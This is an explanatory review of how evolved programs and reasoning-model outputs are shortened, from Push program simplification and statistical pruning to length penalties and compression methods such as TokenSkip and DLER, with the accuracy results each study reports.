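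Whether the deletion is an improvement depends on the task. If the task was to add one to any number, the original program was wrong above 100 and the deletion fixed it. If the program was meant to return 0 for readings outside a sensor's range, the deletion removed a working feature. The ten training cases are the same for both tasks, so the user can't tell from them which has happened. Preferring short programs assumes that code the tests never needed is more likely to be an accident of evolution than part of the solution. For evolved Push programs this assumption is often right, and simplified versions tend to do better on unseen inputs.

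Adding x = 150 to the training cases would protect the feature, since the deletion would change an error from 0 to 151. But if 151 is the right answer, the deletion is a repair, and the extra case would block that too. The hill-climber rejects any change in the errors, even an improvement, so it can correct a program's answers only on inputs it does not test.

The distinction between exact and test-based simplification is therefore not sharp. Javed and colleagues class the removal of dormant nodes as exact, but one method they cite marks every node as unvisited, runs the fitness cases and deletes whatever the program never reached. In the example, that would include the 0, because no x from 1 to 10 reaches it. The method is guaranteed to be exact only for the cases it ran, as with the Push hill-climber.

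### Pruning by statistical test

Algebraic rules also can't remove code whose effect is too small to matter, such as the second term in x + 10⁻³² for any ordinary x. Numerical simplification deletes a branch if its contribution falls below a threshold. The user has to choose that threshold, and Rockett notes that one earlier method needed six thresholds. Many of these methods also measure a branch's effect only on the nodes just above it. For example, adding 0.000001 to 300 million makes almost no difference, but if a node higher up subtracts the 300 million again, only the small number is left.

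Rockett's method tests how a branch affects the output of the whole tree. It replaces the branch with a constant equal to the branch's average output, then compares the squared errors of the original and pruned trees on a validation set, which the evolutionary run did not use for fitting. The comparison is a permutation test. The method pools the errors from both trees, then 10,000 times deals them at random into two groups and records the difference between the groups. Suppose pruning raises the average error by 0.02. If random dealing produces a gap that large 30% of the time, the rise could easily be chance, and the method accepts the pruning. It rejects the pruning if such a gap occurs less than 5% of the time, with an adjustment for the number of branches it tests.

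A test like this accepts a cut when it detects no harm, so with little data it may accept a damaging one. Rockett's validation sets had only 20 points. He recognises that accepting a bad pruning is the more serious error and chose his adjustment accordingly. Both trees predict the same 20 points, so comparing their errors point by point would usually detect smaller changes than pooling them does.

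In practice, the leniency seems to have made little difference. Rockett ran the method on ten regression problems, with 1,000 evolutionary runs for each setting. Median tree size fell by about 20%, and the typical pruned branch had three nodes, such as x − x or an operation on two constants. He infers that more than 95% of accepted prunings were exact algebraic simplifications, because the test results implied that the original and pruned trees had identical outputs. He had expected far more of the prunings to be approximate.

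That finding may not hold for other kinds of program. Rockett's trees contained only arithmetic, where a branch that is constant on 20 points is very likely constant everywhere. With conditionals, as in the x > 100 example, a branch can be constant on those points and still vary elsewhere. The 20% also understates how much code was removable, since the method only replaces branches with constants and so cannot turn x * 1 into x.

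### Shortening proofs with a checker

Formal proofs allow a stronger check than a set of test cases. In the language Lean, a mathematical proof is written as code, and a checker verifies that the code proves the stated theorem. Developers train language models to write such proofs by rewarding valid ones, regardless of length. *ProofOptimizer* (Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof by the system Seed-Prover of a problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The proof runs to 4,357 lines and has 16 times as many characters as the informal version.

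ProofOptimizer shortens these proofs after the prover has finished. A simple tool first deletes proof commands that do nothing. A language model with 7 billion parameters then writes many candidate replacements, and Lean checks each one. The shortest valid proof becomes the starting point for the next round. If no candidate is both valid and shorter, the current proof stays.

This is a hill-climber like the one for Push, but it uses a language model's rewrites instead of random deletions and Lean's proof check instead of test cases. If a theorem covers all whole numbers, a valid proof covers them too, so the shortened version can't fail on an untested value such as x = 150. The shorter proof may use a different argument from the original, though, whereas a rewritten formula computes the same function as before.

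Gu and colleagues had no collection of long proofs paired with short ones, so they made their own. The model attempted four simplifications of each of 145,000 proofs, Lean checked which were valid, and the model trained on the shortest valid one if it was at least 20% shorter than the original. They repeated this for three rounds. They also tried reinforcement learning, with a reward equal to the fraction cut from the proof, or zero if the new proof was invalid or longer. The model that shortens the proofs was therefore trained for brevity, even though the prover that found them was not.

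Reinforcement learning made single attempts better but more alike. On PutnamBench, a set of university-level competition problems, the average reduction in length from a single attempt rose from 8% to 15%, while the reduction from the best of 32 attempts fell from 26% to 21%. Repeated shortening benefits from varied attempts, and Gu and colleagues used the model without reinforcement learning for it.

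After six rounds of 64 attempts and two of 1,024, the average proof had shrunk from 334 tokens to 75 on miniF2F and from 1,468 to 811 on PutnamBench, the harder set. Gu and colleagues report reductions of 87% and 57%, which they calculate by averaging the percentage reduction for each proof. Total tokens fell by about 78% and 45%, because long proofs shrank proportionally less than short ones. Four of Seed-Prover's Olympiad proofs shrank by 44% to 54%.

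Lean guarantees only that a shortened proof is valid, so its other qualities depend on which measure the user chooses to minimise. Most of the shorter proofs were also faster to check, but a few were much slower because a short brute-force command had replaced a longer, more efficient argument. When Gu and colleagues minimised checking effort instead of length, these slow proofs disappeared from the miniF2F results, and the resulting proofs were only slightly longer.

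### Cutting a reasoning trace and retraining the model

Unlike code, an ordinary chain of thought has no checker that can certify that a shortened version still leads to its answer. Trace pruning shortens the text without that guarantee, then trains the model to write in the shortened style. *Ring-Zero* had the model delete whatever it classified as redundant. *TokenSkip* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2025) removes individual tokens.

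TokenSkip first has the model answer a set of training questions and discards every trace that ends in a wrong answer. A small language model then scores the importance of each token in the remaining traces. It was trained on text in which GPT-4 had labelled the tokens worth keeping. TokenSkip deletes the lowest-scoring tokens until a chosen fraction of the trace remains, between 50% and 100%. This tends to remove words such as "so" and "since", while numbers and equations mostly stay. In a problem about three people's ages, "Marcus is five years younger than Deanna" becomes "Marcus five younger". Finally, the original model trains on the shortened traces, with the fraction written after each question, so that users can later choose how much to compress.

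TokenSkip checks that the answers are correct before it prunes the traces but does not check the traces afterwards, so a trace that has lost a necessary step still goes into the training data with a correct answer. Xia and colleagues show that a model can restore full sentences from some compressed traces, which is encouraging, but TokenSkip does not test every trace this way. *Not All Tokens Are What You Need In Thinking* (2025), which presents a competing method, reports that TokenSkip can remove tokens needed to conclude the reasoning, and that models trained this way may fail to stop properly.

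The trainer could check each shortened trace directly by giving it to the model, asking for the answer several times and discarding the trace if the answers are wrong. But a capable model may fill in a missing step or solve the problem without the trace. The age problem needs only one subtraction and one multiplication, and most current models would get it right unaided. Passing would therefore show only that the trace did not mislead the model, since a trace with missing steps could also pass.

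The loss in accuracy depends on the model and on how much TokenSkip removes. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct went from 313 tokens to 181 and lost less than 0.4 percentage points. The smaller LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 86.2% to 78.2% on the same test when Xia and colleagues asked for half the length. The original traces were only a few hundred tokens long. Xia and colleagues did not test models that write thousands of tokens, where whole detours could be removed, and in any case TokenSkip only trims words within steps.

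### Learning from the shorter of two answers

Trainers can choose among responses the model wrote in full instead of cutting text from them. In shortest-sample training, the model answers each question several times, trainers use an answer key to discard the wrong responses, and the model trains on the shortest one left. Editing can't have left a gap in the reasoning, though the model may have skipped a step itself.

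Because only the final answer is checked, choosing the shortest correct response favours lucky guesses. Suppose a question has four options and the model produces eight quick guesses along with several careful solutions. At least one guess will be right with probability 1 − 0.75⁸, or about 90%. The shortest correct response will then usually be a guess, and the model will train on it as an example of good reasoning. This problem is much less likely for questions with numerical answers. The method also helps least with hard questions, because a question with one correct response offers no choice of length, and a question with none drops out of the training data.

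Preference training uses the longer responses as well. The trainer builds pairs, with a short correct response as the preferred one and a longer response, right or wrong, as the rejected one. A common method, direct preference optimisation, then minimises

loss = −log σ(β · [Δ(preferred) − Δ(rejected)])

where Δ is how much the log-probability of a response has changed since training began, σ is the same sigmoid as in Arora and Zanette's reward, and β sets the strength. Only the gap between the two changes matters. If the preferred response's log-probability falls by 2 and the rejected one's by 10, the gap is 8 and the loss has gone down, even though the model is now less likely to write the response it was supposed to learn. The answer key again takes part only when the trainer builds the pairs. The loss itself has no term for whether the model's new responses are correct.

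### Merging models and training a second time

Merging needs no training examples at all. It takes one model that reasons at length and another that answers briefly, and averages them weight by weight:

merged weight = (1 − a) · long-model weight + a · short-model weight

With a at 0.5, corresponding weights of 0.8 and 0.4 in the two models become 0.6. The models must have the same architecture, and they usually come from the same base model, since otherwise the same weight may have unrelated functions in each. A language model's output is not a linear function of its weights, so averaging does not guarantee reasoning of intermediate length, or even sensible text. The procedure includes no check for this, so the developer has to test the merged model and try other values of a if it does badly.

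Second-phase compression resumes reinforcement learning with a length penalty once the model can solve most of its training questions. The company Moonshot AI compared it with merging, shortest-sample training and preference training on its Kimi k1.5 model. It can use any reward from a single-phase run, but the reward's effect depends on how well the model already performs. In the earlier linear-penalty example, giving up early increased the average reward because the model solved the question only 5% of the time. If the first phase has raised that to 60%, giving up still saves 7.9 points but loses 60. The all-correct gate would also apply the penalty to more groups than at the start of training.

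This method checks every new rollout against the answer key throughout training. A wrong answer lowers the reward but does not undo the update that caused it, whereas the Push hill-climber undoes any edit that changes the program's error. A developer could come closer to this by saving the model at intervals, rerunning a fixed set of questions and returning to an earlier version if accuracy has dropped.

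Even then, the developer would have to compare averages rather than single cases. A model that scores 900 out of 1,000 before and after compression may now fail 50 questions it used to get right and pass 50 it used to fail. Comparing question by question can't reliably identify these swaps, because answers also vary by chance. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of getting each of the 1,000 questions right. If the unchanged model were run twice, the results would differ on about 180 questions, so a rule that allowed no differences would reject a model that hadn't been compressed at all.

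## Which remedy keeps evolved programs accurate?

Simplifying a finished program can make it more accurate on unseen inputs, while mild parsimony pressure during a run seems to leave accuracy roughly unchanged. Each remedy was compared with doing nothing, in different experiments on different kinds of program, so the results don't show which of the two is better.

Algebraic simplification does not affect accuracy, because it preserves the program's output on every input. Only test-based deletion can make a program better or worse on unseen cases.

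### Simplifying programs that already pass their tests

The best evidence on test-based deletion comes from Helmuth and colleagues. They used 24 problems from introductory programming homework, such as counting the odd numbers in a list. PushGP, which evolves Push programs, had already run 100 times on each problem. Those runs produced 899 programs that passed every training case, between 1 and 100 per problem. A program counted as generalising only if it also passed all of the problem's unseen test cases.

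Because the deletions are random, the researchers simplified every program 100 times with each of five methods (the original hill-climber and its four variants), using 10,000 steps per attempt. This produced about 450,000 simplified programs.

Simplification raised the share of programs that generalised from 65% to 76%. It repaired 34% of the programs that had failed the unseen tests and broke just over 1.2% of those that had passed. Out of 1,000 evolved programs, it would repair about 120 and break about 8. The low breakage rate matters as much as the repairs, because someone with a newly evolved program doesn't know whether it generalises.

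Helmuth and colleagues suggest that deleting code can repair a program because large programs contain ad hoc pieces that fit particular training cases without capturing the underlying rule. Their data fit this idea, since most of the repaired programs had shrunk to a size below about 25, while most of those that stayed large still failed. But the analysis pooled all the problems, and some of the pattern may arise because an easy problem is likely to have both a short solution and one that generalises. The researchers call the link between size and generalisation a correlation, "if not causation". The link also didn't hold between methods. The original hill-climber produced the smallest programs but ranked last of the five for generalisation, although the differences in generalisation were not statistically significant.

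The averages depend heavily on a few problems. Seven of the 24 problems, all ones that PushGP solves often, supplied 620 of the 899 programs. The risk that simplification would break a program also varied. On the Double Letters problem, simplification left five of the six programs as sound as before. The sixth generalised before simplification, but only 37 of the 100 versions that the original hill-climber produced from it still did.

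Several limits apply to the headline figures:

- The experiment covered only programs that had already passed every training case. It can't show what to do with a run that never finds one.
- Twenty-two of the 24 problems got in because at least one run had produced a program that generalised. The repair rate may well be lower on problems where none ever has.
- All the programs were in Push, which tolerates almost any deletion. PushGP programs also show no general tendency to grow over a run, so their surplus code isn't typical bloat.

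Helmuth and colleagues recommend that PushGP users always simplify their results. They are more cautious about other systems and note that programming problems clearly behave differently from regression and classification.

### Turning up the pressure during a run

In 2006, Luke and Panait tested nine ways of penalising program size during evolution on four problems, combining each with a depth limit. As they increased the penalty, the mean size of the programs fell while the best fitness held steady, but past a certain point fitness got worse.

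One likely reason is that strong pressure, like the linear penalty, favours programs that have lost working code along with ineffective code. It may also make the population settle too early on small, poor programs. Users don't know the turning point in advance and have to repeat the search at several strengths to find it, whereas they can discard a bad simplification.

Luke and Panait measured the mean program size in the population but not how well the final programs generalise. For some classic test problems, this omission makes no difference. Even-5 parity, for example, has only 32 possible inputs, so a program that passes them all is correct on every input. When the task is to learn from a sample of data, a good training score is much weaker evidence that a program will be accurate on new data.

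### Parsimony pressure on unseen data

Gagné, Schoenauer and colleagues, in *Genetic Programming, Validation Sets, and Parsimony Pressure*, tested evolved programs on unseen data. The programs sorted cases into two classes, such as spam and ordinary e-mail, on six public data sets. They ran each configuration 100 times per data set, with 1,000 programs and 100 generations in each run. They used lexicographic parsimony, a mild form of pressure in which size only breaks ties between equally fit programs.

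| Data set | Test error without pressure | Test error with pressure | Computation saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 3.4% | 3.5% | 78% |
| Contraceptive choice | 31.2% | 31.7% | 10% |
| German credit | 29.3% | 29.1% | 23% |
| Radar signals | 10.5% | 10.1% | 33% |
| Diabetes | 25.2% | 24.7% | 30% |
| Spam | 13.6% | 14.2% | 17% |

Test error rose slightly on three data sets and fell slightly on the other three. No difference exceeded 0.6 percentage points, while the standard deviation between runs was roughly 2 to 6 points. Gagné and colleagues also counted every operation the programs carried out, and the saving in computation was much clearer. On the breast cancer data, the average tree shrank from 83 nodes to 22.

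Smaller trees did not overfit less, though. On the credit data, size pressure shrank the average tree from 175 nodes to 142, but the gap between training and test error barely changed, from 6.6 points to 6.5. One likely reason is that breaking ties by size mostly removes code that never affects the output. Rockett's pruned trees, which also consisted of arithmetic, support this explanation, since nearly all the accepted cuts were exact. Push programs have more ways to treat one training case differently from the rest, so deleting code can correct more overfitting.

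Stronger preferences for small programs can reduce accuracy. Gagné and colleagues cite a 1999 study by Cavaretta and Chellapilla in which a bias towards low complexity sometimes increased error on unseen data.

Another of their configurations is closer to the second remedy, because size did not affect breeding. The system held back a third of the training data as a validation set. In each generation, it took the programs that no other program beat on both size and error, scored them on the validation set and remembered the best one so far. On the credit data, this gave a test error of 29.5% and trees averaging 78 nodes, compared with 142 under parsimony pressure. Using both methods reduced the average to 55 nodes, with a test error of 29.6%. On the breast cancer data, using both gave trees averaging 6.5 nodes and a test error of 3.3%.

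Considering size only at the final choice did not always give the smaller program. On average, the validation method produced smaller programs than parsimony pressure on the credit, diabetes and contraceptive data, but larger ones on the breast cancer and radar data. It picks a different program instead of shortening one, so it isn't simplification, and it leaves a third less data for the search.

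The validation scores were also too optimistic. On the credit data, the chosen programs had an average error of 27.3% on the validation set and 29.5% on the test set. Gagné and colleagues suspect that the system checked so many candidates that some fitted the validation data by chance. Using one small validation set to choose among hundreds of simplified programs carries the same risk.

### Taking the smallest program from many runs

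A link between size and generalisation also appears in a search that isn't genetic programming. *Stepping Stones to Inductive Synthesis of Low-Level Looping Programs* (Rosin, 2019) describes MAKESPEARE, a hill-climber that alters one program at a time instead of breeding a population. Its programs resemble assembly language, and for most problems each has 32 instruction slots. A program earns a point for every correct output value. Once it gets every training case right, it also earns a point for each slot whose instruction does nothing. The search therefore favours shorter programs only after they get every training case right, much as with the correctness gates for reasoning models.

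Rosin compared generalisation at different stages, averaging over the 18 problems the system solved. Of all the fully correct programs the search accepted, 79.9% also passed every unseen test. This rose to 84.3% for the shortest programs from each successful run, and to 100% when he kept only the runs that had reached the smallest size found for their problem.

The rise from 79.9% to 84.3% probably understates the effect of shortening, because the lower figure already includes programs that the search had partly shortened. The 100% calls for more caution because, on two of the problems, only one run in 100 produced a program that generalised, so a perfect score there may be based on a single program. Reaching 100% also takes many runs, since nobody knows which program is smallest until other runs have failed to produce a smaller one.

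For comparison, Rosin also ran an ordinary hill-climber, which accepts every small gain. In the Collatz problem, a program must count the steps a number takes to reach 1 when even numbers are halved and odd numbers are multiplied by three and increased by one. The hill-climber accumulated surplus code in the form of special cases that gave a fixed answer for a certain range of inputs. Its training score kept rising while its test score stalled. MAKESPEARE gathers candidates over a long period and accepts only the best one. It found a short loop that repeatedly multiplied by three and divided by four while counting the steps. The loop was only partly right, but it generalised fairly well and led to a full solution. No size penalty was active at that stage. The better program came from refusing small gains, so a size penalty is not the only way to avoid code that memorises cases.

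### Why the results can't be ranked

These studies use different measures, including two for generalisation. Helmuth and colleagues, like Rosin, report the share of programs that get every unseen case right. Gagné and colleagues report the average share of cases that a program gets wrong. If a program goes from getting 99% of unseen cases right to 100%, it changes from a failure to a success on the first measure but improves by only one percentage point on the second. The 11-point gain from simplification therefore can't be compared with the near-zero effect of parsimony pressure.

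None of the four studies tested both remedies on the same problems with the same budget. Helmuth and colleagues had no penalised runs for comparison, Luke and Panait did not simplify their final programs, and Gagné and colleagues never shortened a program after choosing it. Rosin did not test the search without its bonus for brevity.

Giving both remedies the same number of generations would not make their computing budgets equal either. Simplification adds computation at the end, equal to about 3% of a run with 1,000 programs and 300 generations, while parsimony pressure reduces computation throughout the run. On the credit data, Gagné and colleagues' penalised runs used 5.73 billion operations instead of 7.43 billion. At their average number of operations per generation, the difference would have allowed about 30% more generations. Those extra generations might not have improved accuracy,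 particularly on data where programs already overfit.

Strong evidence supports simplifying a Push program after it has passed its training cases. Simplifying takes little extra work, and in this experiment repairs outnumbered breakages by about 14 to 1. The main argument for mild parsimony pressure is that it saves computation without a clear loss of accuracy. Strong pressure is harder to justify on accuracy alone, because these results show no gain to offset the risk that Luke and Panait found.

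### When a language model writes the edits

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve and its successors replace random crossover and mutation with edits by a language model. Evidence on bloat in these systems is still limited and conflicting.

*LLM-Meta-SR* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) contains the clearest report of bloat. Zhang and colleagues used a language model to evolve selection operators, the code that decides which programs in a genetic programming system become parents. Without size control, the average code length rose over the generations. They say that language models tend to write overly long or intricate code during optimisation, and that redundant logic then accumulates much as it does in ordinary genetic programming. Long code also costs more, because the developer pays for every token the model reads in the parents and writes in the child.

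They link the growth to stalled performance and control bloat during evolution. The finished system produced operators that outperformed nine designed by experts. This result doesn't isolate the effect of controlling size, because the system also chose parents with complementary strengths and included expert knowledge in the prompt.

By contrast, programs grew little in the runs that Pelleriti and colleagues analysed, and they shrank in *Code Evolution for Control*. Not all growth is bloat, either. On Pelleriti and colleagues' mathematical tasks, the count of numerical constants rose by 70%, about twice the percentage increase in lines, and many of those constants were settings that affected the score.

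The contest programs overfitted even though they had hardly grown. Pelleriti and colleagues rescored them and found that two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of the problems checked. A penalty on growth would have had little effect on these programs. A language model can fit the public tests without adding length, by changing a constant or replacing one rule with another of the same length.

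In these systems, the model also often restores lines it has deleted. In a typical run, about 30% of the lines it added were exact copies of lines deleted earlier in the same lineage, usually about five iterations before. That share rose during 118 of 121 runs. If parsimony pressure favours a shorter program during the run, the model might therefore write the deleted lines back in. Lines deleted after the last generation stay deleted because the model makes no further changes.

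Pelleriti and colleagues tested one kind of clean-up after the fact, which adjusted the programs' constants but removed no code. They tuned 36 programs from partway through mathematical runs, using 24 evaluations for each. Twenty-two improved. For 15 of them, the researchers also compared the tuned score with the full run's best, and tuning matched or beat it 13 times.

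## Which remedy keeps reasoning models accurate?

A length penalty can leave a reasoning model as accurate as before or reduce its correct answers by a third. Compression after the fact has a similarly wide range of results. The outcome depends largely on how heavily the training weights brevity against accuracy and on how hard the questions are for the model. Timing may matter too, but few experiments test it, because nearly all the models studied could already reason before the penalty began.

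### A higher reward for a less accurate model

The plainest failure comes from Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Latent Thinking*. They first taught Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model from Meta, to write out solutions to school arithmetic problems. As a baseline for their own method, they then trained it with GRPO and this reward:

reward = correct − 0.005 × tokens

After 50 training steps, the average response to a GSM8K question had shrunk from 78.4 tokens to 29.4, and accuracy had dropped from 53.9% to 35.6%. Yet the average reward rose:

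before: 0.539 − 0.005 × 78.4 = 0.147

after: 0.356 − 0.005 × 29.4 = 0.209

The optimisation worked, but the reward was at fault. Under this reward, saving one token offsets the loss of half a percentage point of accuracy. The model saved 49 tokens, enough to offset a loss of 24.5 points, and lost only 18.3, so its reward rose.

The same calculation for all four test sets gives a mixed picture:

| Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tokens before | Tokens after | Reward before | Reward after |
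|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 53.9% | 35.6% | 78.4 | 29.4 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| GSM-Hard | 15.3% | 8.1% | 97.3 | 39.5 | −0.33 | −0.12 |
| SVAMP | 64.3% | 54.3% | 40.1 | 16.6 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| MultiArith | 97.8% | 83.9% | 41.3 | 17.7 | 0.77 | 0.75 |

On GSM-Hard, which has GSM8K-style questions with larger numbers, the average reward was negative from the start. A model that wrote almost nothing and got every question wrong would have scored higher. On MultiArith, the easiest test, the reward rose to 0.78 after 30 steps and then fell below where it began, so the responses became too short even for a reward that penalised length. One likely reason is that the model learned to write briefly in general, which still raised the reward on other questions.

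A correctness gate with the same per-token penalty would probably have reversed the incentive. If correct answers are of average length, the gated reward, accuracy × (1 − 0.005 × tokens), is 0.33 on GSM8K before training and 0.30 after it. Xie and colleagues' own method uses a gate with a penalty of 0.01 per token, and that stage of training raised GSM8K accuracy from 43.7% to 46.5% with hardly any change in length. The comparison is loose because their model can pack several words of reasoning into one internal vector, and the penalty counts only written tokens.

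The Llama model also had little to cut, since 78 tokens is only a few sentences. By contrast, *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* reports that a model with 7 billion parameters could still answer GSM8K questions after its reasoning was shortened by 90%, and suggests that the questions were too easy for it. The model left out the separate thinking section in most of its GSM8K responses but kept it for harder questions. The paper also warns that accuracy collapses once responses become shorter than the model's ability allows.

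### Too short and too long

If some reasoning is necessary and some is surplus, accuracy should peak at an intermediate length. To look for that peak, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota trained small models on mathematics with several length penalties, each at several strengths, in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*. They then compared the trained models' accuracy and average response length.

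The first version of the paper, from February 2026, covers two models. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already learned to reason from the outputs of the much larger DeepSeek-R1, was most accurate at an intermediate length, under moderate penalties. Qwen3-1.7B-Base had no such training. Its accuracy generally rose with response length, so every increase in the penalty made it less accurate. Nohara and colleagues concluded that penalties may hinder a model that is still learning to reason but can help one that already reasons well.

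That would be a good reason to wait before penalising length, but the evidence is thin because it comes from only one model of each kind, and the two differed in other ways. For example, the base model's responses to the same question varied far more in length, which made two of the training methods unstable. The later version of *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, for ICML 2026, covers more models and code generation, and reports that accuracy generally peaks at an intermediate length.

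The exceptions in that version were two models whose accuracy on the 2025 AIME kept rising with length, from 13.3% to 21.5% for Qwen3-4B-Base and from 27.4% to 35.6% for Qwen3-1.7B. Only the first is a base model, so a lack of earlier training can't be the whole explanation. Nohara and colleagues point out that this test was the hardest of their four in mathematics, and that even their longest responses may have been too short to reach the peak in accuracy. This fits *When More Is Less*, which reports that accuracy rises and then falls with reasoning length, and that the best length is longer for harder tasks and shorter for more capable models.

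Very short reasoning fails for obvious reasons, but the decline in accuracy when reasoning gets long is harder to understand. Nohara and colleagues explain it by distinguishing sample accuracy, the share of single responses that are correct, from mode accuracy, the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is correct.

Suppose a model answers two questions ten times each. With short reasoning, it gets the first question right nine times. It gets the second right four times and gives the same wrong answer the other six. Sample accuracy is 65% and mode accuracy is 50%. With long reasoning, it gets the first question right six times and the second five times, and its wrong answers are all different. Sample accuracy falls to 55%, but mode accuracy rises to 100%.

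The trained models showed a similar pattern. Past the peak, the most common answer was right at least as often as before, but more of the individual responses differed from it, which Nohara and colleagues call dispersion. At the short end, the most common answer was wrong more often, which they call under-thinking. Training time and cut-off answers are unlikely to explain the peak, because it remained when they compared runs of equal training time and when they doubled the evaluation limit to 64,000 tokens.

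The best response length therefore depends on how people use the model. Shortening the longest responses helps someone who takes a single response, but may hurt someone who samples many and takes the majority answer, because the vote already removes much of the variation in the answers.

### What stronger penalties do

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Compression Regularization*, tracked the effect of length penalties during training. They tested two designs, each at three strengths. One rewards responses for staying within a fixed length budget, and the other, from Kimi k1.5, compares each response's length with the rest of its group. Stronger penalties shortened responses faster but lost more accuracy for the same reduction in length.

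Wang and colleagues also tracked the correlation between length and correctness within each group of rollouts. They read a negative correlation, where shorter responses are more likely to be correct, as a sign of overthinking, and a positive one as a sign of underthinking. For example, if a group has four responses of 2,000, 3,000, 4,000 and 7,000 tokens and only the longest is wrong, the correlation is about −0.93. The average correlation was negative at the start of training and moved towards zero as the penalty shortened responses.

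The trend is useful, but a correlation alone can't establish that reading. Wang and colleagues cut responses off at 8,192 tokens during training. A response that hits the limit usually has no answer, so it is both very long and wrong. Such responses would make the early correlation negative even if no finished response contained a redundant step, and they would disappear as responses got shorter. Wang and colleagues also note that a batch average can't identify which response or step is redundant.

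Their alternative has no length penalty. For each question, it gives extra weight in the update to the shortest correct rollout in the group, and otherwise follows ordinary GRPO. With four correct answers of 400, 600, 800 and 1,600 tokens, only the 400-token answer gets the bonus, and the longest is not penalised. If every answer is wrong, there is no bonus. The method resembles shortest-sample training, including the risk of reinforcing a lucky guess, but it works during reinforcement learning and keeps the correctness reward.

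The table gives average accuracy over seven mathematics tests, with average tokens in brackets:

| Model | GRPO alone | Fixed-budget penalty | Group-based penalty | Shortest-correct bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 70.6% (5,998) | 67.6% (4,311) | 64.4% (3,967) | 71.7% (5,133) |
| Qwen3-4B | 69.5% (5,689) | 66.3% (4,712) | 60.3% (2,993) | 71.3% (4,716) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.6% (7,384) | 61.6% (5,585) | 60.6% (5,792) | 61.7% (6,448) |

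The clearest comparison is on Qwen3-4B, where the fixed-budget penalty and the bonus led to almost exactly the same length, but accuracy was five points higher with the bonus. On the DeepSeek model, the penalties didn't reduce accuracy on average, and the fixed-budget penalty matched the bonus's accuracy with fewer tokens.

Two further runs on Qwen3-4B help explain why the bonus works. When Wang and colleagues gave it to all rollouts, responses averaged 6,541 tokens, so it matters that only the shortest receive it. When they kept the bonus and removed the ordinary GRPO objective, responses were short but accuracy fell to 68.4%, because the bonus alone does nothing to discourage wrong answers.

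All three models could already reason before this training started, so in that sense the penalties were second-phase compression. They still lowered the Qwen models' accuracy by between three and nine points. A penalty can therefore do harm even when it is applied only after a model can reason.

### Is the training algorithm to blame?

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *DLER*, offer a different diagnosis. The team, from the chip maker NVIDIA, argues that researchers have blamed the length penalty for faults in the optimisation. They used hard truncation at 4,000 tokens, with zero reward for longer responses. With plain GRPO, the 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 got steadily worse on the 2024 AIME. Liu and colleagues identify three faults and fix each one:

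- Truncation makes the rewards noisier, because many responses suddenly score zero. The variance of the advantages rose from 0.29 with a 16,000-token limit to 0.40 with a 4,000-token one. GRPO divides by each group's own standard deviation, which is an unreliable figure from 16 rollouts. DLER still subtracts the group's mean but divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch of 512 questions.
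- GRPO limits how far one update can raise a token's probability, typically to 1.2 times its old value. A token at 60% can go to 72%, but a token at 1% can only reach 1.2%. The tokens that hit this ceiling were largely rare hesitation words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively". DLER raises the ceiling.
- At the start, all 16 rollouts scored zero on nearly half the questions, mostly because they ran over the limit. Later, all 16 were correct on about 40%. DLER discards both sorts of question and samples others until the batch is full.

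With the first fix alone, the model scored about three points higher on the AIME than with GRPO, at roughly the same response length. With all three fixes, it regained its original accuracy. Its average response over five mathematics tests fell from 7,747 tokens to 2,405, while its AIME score went from 55.4% to 55.6% and its scores on the other four tests rose by between 0.6 and 4.1 points. The 1.5-billion-parameter model improved more, using 77% fewer tokens and gaining 4.6 points on the AIME.

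This is good evidence for part of the claim, because changing the algorithm recovered the lost accuracy while the model, the training questions and the 4,000-token limit stayed the same. The result contradicts the warning in *Mitigating Overthinking through Reasoning Shaping* (2025) that any mechanism for shortening reasoning risks a sharp drop in performance, because reasoning models owe their advantage to the extra tokens.

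But DLER's main results compare the trained model with the model before training, not with one trained by the same recipe without a tight limit. Reinforcement learning usually improves accuracy by itself. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, GRPO with no length penalty raised the same DeepSeek model's AIME score by 6.5 points. (The two studies put its starting score at 41% and 55%, so only changes within each study are comparable.) If DLER's recipe would have produced a similar gain without the 4,000-token limit, then the limit reduced accuracy, even though the trained model scores the same as the starting model.

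The choice of model also favours the claim. On this DeepSeek model, Wang and colleagues found that length penalties didn't reduce average accuracy, even with plain GRPO and its low ceiling. The losses they found were on the Qwen3 models, which DLER's experiments didn't include. When Liu and colleagues tried a stronger model, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B, its AIME score fell from 66.4% to 63.5%. They attribute the drop to public training questions that were too easy for the model. It may also be chance, since with only 480 responses per score, sampling noise alone could produce a gap of two or three points.

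A better algorithm also can't fix a reward that gives too much weight to brevity relative to accuracy. Truncation doesn't penalise length below its limit, so a model whose responses are already under 4,000 tokens gains nothing by sacrificing accuracy to shorten them further. DLER's responses grew again after an initial drop, using up the tokens available under the limit. The reward in the Llama experiment penalises every token, so a more effective optimiser would presumably have found the short, wrong answers sooner.

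Liu and colleagues also tried their recipe with other penalties, including one from a method called Laser. With that penalty, the recipe outperformed the models that Laser's developers had released, at a similar or shorter response length. They conclude that, once the optimisation is sound, the choice of penalty only moves a model along a curve on which shorter responses are less accurate. Their finding therefore concerns how much accuracy is lost for a given reduction in length, and doesn't show that the loss can be avoided. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) offers a different but compatible diagnosis, attributing the problem to the way the reward combines length with correctness and to penalties that don't suit the difficulty of the question.

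Shorter responses also allow more attempts in the same computing time, a benefit that single-response scores don't measure. The small DLER model could write 128 responses to an AIME question in 52 seconds, less time than its parent needed for one. At least one of the 128 was correct on 80% of questions. The extra attempts help only if the user can recognise a correct one, for example by running a program's tests.

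### Compressing a model that already reasons well

For Kimi k1.5, Moonshot AI took a strong reasoning model and tried four ways to shorten its responses: merging, training on the shortest samples, preference training and a second phase of reinforcement learning. According to the blogger morluto, the second phase started from a checkpoint that balanced accuracy and length well, and used a stronger length penalty and a much lower limit on response length.

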